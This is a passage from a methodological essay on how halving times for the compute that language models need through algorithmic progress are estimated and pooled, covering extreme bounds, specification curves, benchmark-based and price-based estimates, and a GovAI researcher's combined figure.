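Both methods would at least give a poor equation less weight than a good one. For halving times, though, the weights would look more scientific than they are.

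### Extreme bounds

In the 1980s the economist Edward Leamer proposed that researchers list every specification they consider reasonable and report the lowest and highest results, without weighting the specifications. If a conclusion holds at both extremes, it holds for every specification on the list.

A strict version takes each equation's own 90% interval and reports the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. In the invented example, this gives 6.2 to 19.6 months. If at least one equation on the list is right and its interval is valid, this range, unlike the pooled one, is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time, because it includes that equation's whole interval. Near-duplicates also have little effect on it, since a second copy of an equation doesn't change the lowest or highest bound.

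The drawback is that the worst specification can determine the answer. For example, Ho and colleagues excluded the compute-only equation, which gives halving times of roughly 1 to 5 months. Adding it to the conference pool as a fourteenth entry would move the pooled median only to about the 46th percentile of the current pool, but it would put the lower extreme at around one month or less, whatever the other 13 gave.

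An interval that spans the extremes of all specifications tends to widen as more are added, so careful researchers who try many alternatives end up with vaguer conclusions than those who try few. Suppose the list included the variant that defines training data as tokens seen and assumes one epoch where the number is unknown. The interval would no longer rule out zero progress, because some refits of that variant show efficiency getting worse. Most readers would conclude that the variant is bad, rather than that algorithms might not have improved since 2012.

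### Reporting every specification

Psychologists have the same problem when they decide which participants to exclude, how to code answers and which variables to adjust for. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that each combination of processing choices turns the same raw data into a different dataset, which can give a different result. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the reasonable combinations and report all the results.

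Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a similar method for analytic decisions that are "simultaneously defensible, arbitrary, and motivated". It has three steps:

1. List the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. Plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each one.
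3. Test whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect.

For halving times, the plot would be the most useful part. If all the short halving times came from the same definition of training data, for instance, readers would see it immediately in the plot but not in a range of 2 to 22 months. The joint test would be less informative because it tests whether there was any progress, which few people doubt, rather than the disputed question of how fast it was. To run the test, a researcher could remove the fitted time trend from the losses, resample the papers and refit every specification, then count how often at least as many of them show progress as in the real data.

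Ho and colleagues plot the refits for each of 13 equations but vary only the equation. A fuller analysis could combine these equations with the five published treatments of training data, the two treatments of papers with several models, and the inclusion or exclusion of models trained on the test text. This would give 13 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 260 specifications, or 26,000 fits with 100 bootstrap refits each. That is feasible, since cross-validating 90 specifications on about 190 language models already takes around 17,000 fits.

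The extra choices would probably change the interval. In the conference version, the preferred model has a median halving time of 6.1 months. Ho and colleagues also report eight variants of it that add an irreducible loss or a vocabulary term, allow for within-paper correlation, restrict the sample, or measure training data differently. All eight have shorter medians, between 1.7 and 5.8 months, while pooling across equations raises the median to 7.5 months. The published range therefore includes the choices that lengthen the halving time but leaves out several that shorten it. Some of those short estimates are unreliable, but a reader who saw only the 2-to-22-month range would not know they existed.

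### Which specifications are reasonable?

A multiverse analysis is only as good as the specifications it includes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, accept that a single analysis may not represent the valid alternatives, even if it was preregistered. But they warn that including many poorly justified specifications can hide a real effect. They recommend treating specifications as interchangeable only if all of them measure the same thing and estimate the same effect with similar precision.

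Several variants of the halving-time analysis fail one of these tests:

- Dataset size and tokens seen measure different things when a model reads the same text many times.
- An equation with a separate term for the transformer estimates the pace of the remaining progress, so its halving time is not an alternative estimate of total progress.
- Dropping about 100 models with an unknown number of epochs leaves a much less precise estimate than keeping them.

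Researchers should still report such variants, but should not give them equal weight when averaging them with the others. When it is unclear whether two choices are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest treating the multiverse as exploratory.

A larger disagreement is over which equations belong in the pool. At small compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is a halving time of about 20 months or more. Their experiments suggest that savings grow with scale. If so, it is a mistake to estimate a single halving time for all scales. Of the 13 pooled equations, only equation 13 lets the exponents differ between transformers and older designs. Someone who accepts the experimental evidence would give that equation most of the weight or reject the whole pool.

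Ho and colleagues expect their core results to hold even if future algorithms follow different scaling laws, partly because many statistical models gave consistent estimates. But nearly all of the pooled equations are variations on the Chinchilla law, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the law suits older designs. Ho and colleagues were more cautious when they announced the March results, writing that there was substantial uncertainty about the best way to model algorithmic progress and that resolving it would take much more and better data.

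Researchers can also influence the result by choosing which specifications to include. *Specification Curve* and similar methods make this harder than in a study with one analysis, but they don't prevent it. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking a wider group of researchers to suggest the specifications. For halving times, the group could include critics such as Whitfill and Gundlach, and agree on the list before anyone sees the results.

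### The very short halving times

In a footnote to the conference version, Ho and colleagues write that the lower bounds of both their preferred model and the pooled estimate imply extremely fast progress. They see reason to be sceptical of these numbers but report them for transparency. They promise a fuller discussion, but the cross-reference is broken and prints as "Section ??". In their list of limitations, they write that the shortage of good data can produce "noisy or unrealistic estimates of progress".

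The scepticism is well founded. If the halving time were 0.9 months, the lower 95% bound, required compute would fall about 10,000-fold every year, which is more than any gain directly visible in the whole dataset.

One response is to discard the implausible refits. If a researcher removed the 5% of estimates with the shortest halving times, the lower bound would rise to the 9.75th percentile of the original pool, while the upper bound would move only from the 95th percentile to the 95.25th. Doubts about the shortest estimates are therefore no reason to expect a much lower upper bound.

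However, discarding refits after seeing them is hard to defend, because the cutoff is arbitrary and the bad fits may come from equations whose other estimates are also unreliable. Researchers could make the same judgement openly by choosing a prior on the yearly rate of progress before the analysis and applying it to every equation. The prior would give less weight to a 10,000-fold yearly gain without ruling it out, and others could repeat the analysis with their own prior.

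## Do other data and methods narrow the range?

A researcher can avoid the scaling law by choosing a performance level, finding the models that reached it, and measuring how fast the compute they needed fell. If it fell from C₁ to C₂ in t months, the halving time is

T = t · ln 2 / ln(C₁/C₂)

This calculation needs no scaling exponent, so it largely avoids the problem of separating the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs. But few models reach any given level, and the estimate depends on which level is chosen.

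### Compute at a fixed level

The best-known result of this kind is Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed for AlexNet-level image classification halved every 16 months. They also compared translation systems and found, as Ho and colleagues report, that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. That is a halving time of about six months, so efficiency improved almost three times as fast as in image classification.

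The estimated halving time also depends on the accuracy level chosen within a single task. In Erdil and Besiroglu's vision study, it falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%, so progress looks slower with an easy target than with a hard one.

Erdil and Besiroglu use this to explain why their overall estimate of nine months is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, since AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. Their figures don't support the explanation. AlexNet put the right label first for about 63% of images, and at 60% accuracy their equation gives 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. They also suggest that old networks benefit from modern software libraries when researchers retrain them. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time. A faster library would affect the comparison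 mainly where Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from training time, often by assuming that the hardware ran at 30% of its peak speed.

For language models, Ho and colleagues took a few well-known models as reference points and fitted a line to the compute of later models with a similar loss:

| Reference model | Version of the paper | Halving time | Losses treated as similar | Compute equivalent of that range |
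|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | March 2024 | 14.9 months | 2.87 to 3.06 nats | 3.6-fold |
| GPT-2 | March 2024 | 5.9 months | 2.79 to 2.93 nats | 2.7-fold |
| Gopher | March 2024 | 6.9 months | 1.87 to 2.32 nats | 75-fold |
| Megatron-LM | Conference | 11.7 months | 2.87 to 3.06 nats | 3.6-fold |
| ALiBi | Conference | 16.6 months | Unit unclear | Unknown |

The last column converts differences in loss into differences in compute, using the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues. The models counted as "similar" to Gopher, a large model from 2021, include some that would differ 75-fold in compute even if their algorithms were equally good. If the later models tend to have higher losses, much of their apparent saving in compute comes from worse performance.

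The conference version gives the losses in the ALiBi comparison as 1.18 to 1.34. These values cannot be in nats, because three of the models also appear in the Megatron-LM comparison. They are probably base-10 logarithms of perplexity. Because the two comparisons share models, their results are not independent.

Ho and colleagues point out that the two conference results lie within their pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. However, both lie above the preferred model's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Each comparison has only six or seven labelled models and no published interval, so the results are weak evidence against the preferred model, but they do not support the faster end of its interval. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these comparisons, because the results depend on the reference model and few later models have known compute.

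### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Newer estimates use scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming instead of perplexity. These scores also reflect post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run, so the estimates cover more than the pretraining efficiency that Ho and colleagues measured in 2024.

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Anson Ho and a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks and assumed that

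score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the sigmoid function, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common.

The team then related capability to training compute F:

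C_m = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To keep better algorithms from inflating k, the team estimated it separately within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contributed four models trained with the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. Required compute therefore fell each year by a factor of

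exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

which is a halving time of about 4.7 months.

Across the three generations, the yearly reduction ranges from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold, a halving every two months. Much of this uncertainty comes from k, which is based on only 12 models. The central estimate is 4-fold for Llama 2, which has a k of 0.20, and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, which has a k of 0.12. Like the scaling exponent for loss, k affects the result twice, so even a modest error in k changes the estimate a great deal.

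The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly reduction in compute | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across generations | 4.7 months |
| Trend among the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9-fold | 3 to 40 across generations | 3.8 months |
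| Main estimate, including distilled models | 5-fold | 2 to 40 across families | 5.2 months |
| k from all models, trend among the most capable | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 (95% interval) | 8.4 months |
| k from all models, trend among the most efficient | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 (95% interval) | 6.6 months |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95% interval) | 2.8 months |
| Direct comparison at ten capability levels | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 across levels | 3.6 months |

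Distilled models are those that learn partly from the output of a larger model. The narrowest interval in the table, 2.6 to 4.8, is narrow only because its method uses many more models, and the team expects that method to be biased. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line to all of them counts some of the algorithmic gain as an effect of compute. This makes k too large and makes progress look too slow.

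For the direct comparison, the team divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they tracked the first model and each later one that used less compute than any before it. The estimated reduction in compute is 300-fold a year in the band from 1.3 to 1.6 and 10-fold a year in the band from 1.4 to 1.7, although the two bands share two-thirds of their range. With k at 0.168, models at opposite ends of a band would differ about 6-fold in compute even if their algorithms were equally good, which is as much as a year of progress in the main estimate.

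Direct comparisons can also exaggerate the rate of progress when the models' release dates are close. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement. The team included this example as a warning and considers the direct comparisons less reliable than the main estimate.

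The broader scores may also reflect a real acceleration. The team found that frontier capability began growing roughly twice as fast in April 2024, after the period Ho and colleagues studied. But their method also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used another measure of capability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The evaluation organization METR measures it mainly on software tasks. Whitfill et al. calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed rise in time horizons, then subtracted the growth in physical compute. They estimated that efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, which is a halving time of 6.6 months,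 with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 months.

This central estimate is close to the one Ho and colleagues published for pretraining, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The new figure includes post-training, so both estimates can be right only if post-training added little or pretraining progress slowed. The calculation also depends on how strongly time horizons respond to compute, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They advise caution about applying the result more widely.

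### Why one dataset gave both 16-fold and 60-fold

A forum analysis from December 2025 gives much faster rates for models released between 2023 and 2025. Its author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve index levels, the author found the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute. The slopes were then combined in two ways:

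- A weighted mean of the slopes gives a reduction of about 60-fold a year, a halving time of two months.
- The median slope gives 16-fold a year, a halving time of three months.

The gap comes mainly from one level, an index score of 45, where a line fitted to six models released within seven months falls 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted mean drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median hardly changes, so it is the better summary here, but adding models with less certain compute estimates raises it from 16-fold to 70-fold.

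A commenter argued that the results depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any later model look like a large improvement. The author removed both models and still got 44-fold for the weighted mean and 16-fold for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

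The commenter's broader objection is stronger. The method's estimates range from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold a year, depending on the level and the quality of the compute estimates, so it is very sensitive to choices that should not matter much. With Grok 4 included, the estimate for one level was a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

Following only the record-holders also introduces a bias. Suppose ten equally efficient models reach the same level, and each compute estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate will then be about a third of the true value on average. The record therefore tends to fall as more models reach the level, even if algorithms do not improve.

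Commenters also suggested that developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper had already tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report with those they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, but this could be due to chance. If the difference were real and had built up over two years, removing it would lower the paper's main estimate from 6-fold to about 4-fold.

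The most important objection concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They can reach a given score with less training but need more computation each time someone uses them. In the author's example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, took about one-eleventh of the compute to train that Qwen2.5-72B did, and performed better. The older model had been released seven and a half months earlier. But Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about seven times as much text on the benchmarks and, by the author's estimate, cost about $38 to test, compared with $3.40 for the older model. The saving in training compute therefore overstates the fall in the total cost of doing the same work.

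The author calls the result "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from published methods and train on the output of stronger models. This accounts for part of the gap with the 2024 estimate, which also covers earlier years and leaves out post-training.

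The author's overall judgement was a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, which is a halving time of about 3 months, with a range of 1.6 to 12. The author also predicted that by September 29, 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's index score with a twentieth of its training compute. The critical commenter predicted about a thirteenth, so they disagreed much less about the forecast than about the method.

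### Falling prices

Developers rarely disclose their training compute, but they publish their prices. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) found in Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. If the training compute needed to reach a given score had fallen that fast, it would have halved every 1.2 to 3.8 months.

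These are costs of running a model, and they can fall even if training efficiency doesn't improve. Chips get cheaper and competition cuts profit margins. Developers can also train a small model for longer, or on the output of a larger one, so that it matches a model that costs more to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The price of a given score would then fall while the training compute used to reach it rose.

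*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from algorithms. It starts from the total price of running a benchmark, which accounts for the extra text that reasoning models produce. For leading models, this price fell about 5- to 10-fold a year at a given score. In the forum analysis, by contrast, the price per token fell 37-fold at the median level.

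Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, to reduce the effect of competition and profit margins. Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 1.3-fold a year, which left an algorithmic gain of about 3-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the gain was 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. That gain is equivalent to a halving time of 7.1 months, with a range of 4.4 to 19.3 months.

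This range is narrower than the pooled 2 to 22 months, but it describes the computation needed to run a model. It also comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and the rate depends strongly on which score is used. Tadepalli interprets the similarity to the pretraining rate as agreement between the two kinds of measurement. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since a developer can improve one kind of efficiency by worsening the other.

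### Tadepalli's pooled estimate

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, needed a rate of efficiency progress to model whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or people. In the model, AI systems do part of the research, and better efficiency lets the same chips do more of it. Progress can keep accelerating only if efficiency grows faster than research effort, whose growth Tadepalli puts at 0.86 log points a year. A rate of g log points a year multiplies efficiency by e^g each year, which gives a halving time of 12 · ln 2/g months. Sustained acceleration therefore requires a halving time of less than 9.7 months.

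Tadepalli's central estimate is 0.92 log points a year, a halving time of 9.0 months, which is barely on the fast side of that threshold. The 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, or halving times of about 20 to 4 months. In his simulations, uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

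The estimate combines four sources:

| Source | Weight | Log points a year | Halving time | Spread (log standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, on GPQA Diamond | 1/2 | 1.17 | 7.1 months | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 1/6 | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 0.29 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 1/6 | 0.92 | 9 months | 0.47 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that do not depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | About 8 years | 0.29 (borrowed) |

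The price-based estimate gets half the weight because the model requires the efficiency of running AI systems, not of training them. It gets only half because its data are very limited, while the other three sources cover about a decade and measure computation directly.

The fourth source is the retraining study by Gundlach and colleagues. Tadepalli uses its first version and removes the gains that depend on scale, which leaves only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years.

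The central estimate is the weighted average of the four rates:

(1/2 × 1.17) + (1/6 × 0.99) + (1/6 × 0.92) + (1/6 × 0.09) ≈ 0.92

The slow fourth source has a modest effect on this average. Leaving it out and keeping the other weights in proportion would shorten the halving time from 9.0 to 7.7 months. Averaging halving times instead of rates would give the fourth source far more influence and lengthen the halving time to about 22 months.

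Tadepalli calculates the spread in a similar way, by averaging the log standard deviations of the four sources. The result is 0.40, and the 95% range follows from

0.92 · e^(±1.96 × 0.40)

This rule accounts for each source's own uncertainty but not for the disagreement between sources. If all four sources reported the same rate with the same relative uncertainty, the range would be just as wide as it is when one of them reports a rate more than ten times slower than the rest. If Tadepalli had instead drawn half of his simulated rates from the first source and a sixth from each of the others, the 95% range would have run from about 3 months to 10 years. His range of 4 to 20 months is narrower than the earlier estimates mainly because of how he combined the sources.

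Tadepalli also uses the March 2024 interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for Ho and colleagues, rather than the 2 to 22 months in their conference version. This choice affects the result twice, because Tadepalli applies the same interval to the fourth source, which has no published interval. Updating to the preferred model's conference results would leave the range at about 4 to 20 months, while using the pooled conference result in the same formula would widen it to about 3 to 27 months.
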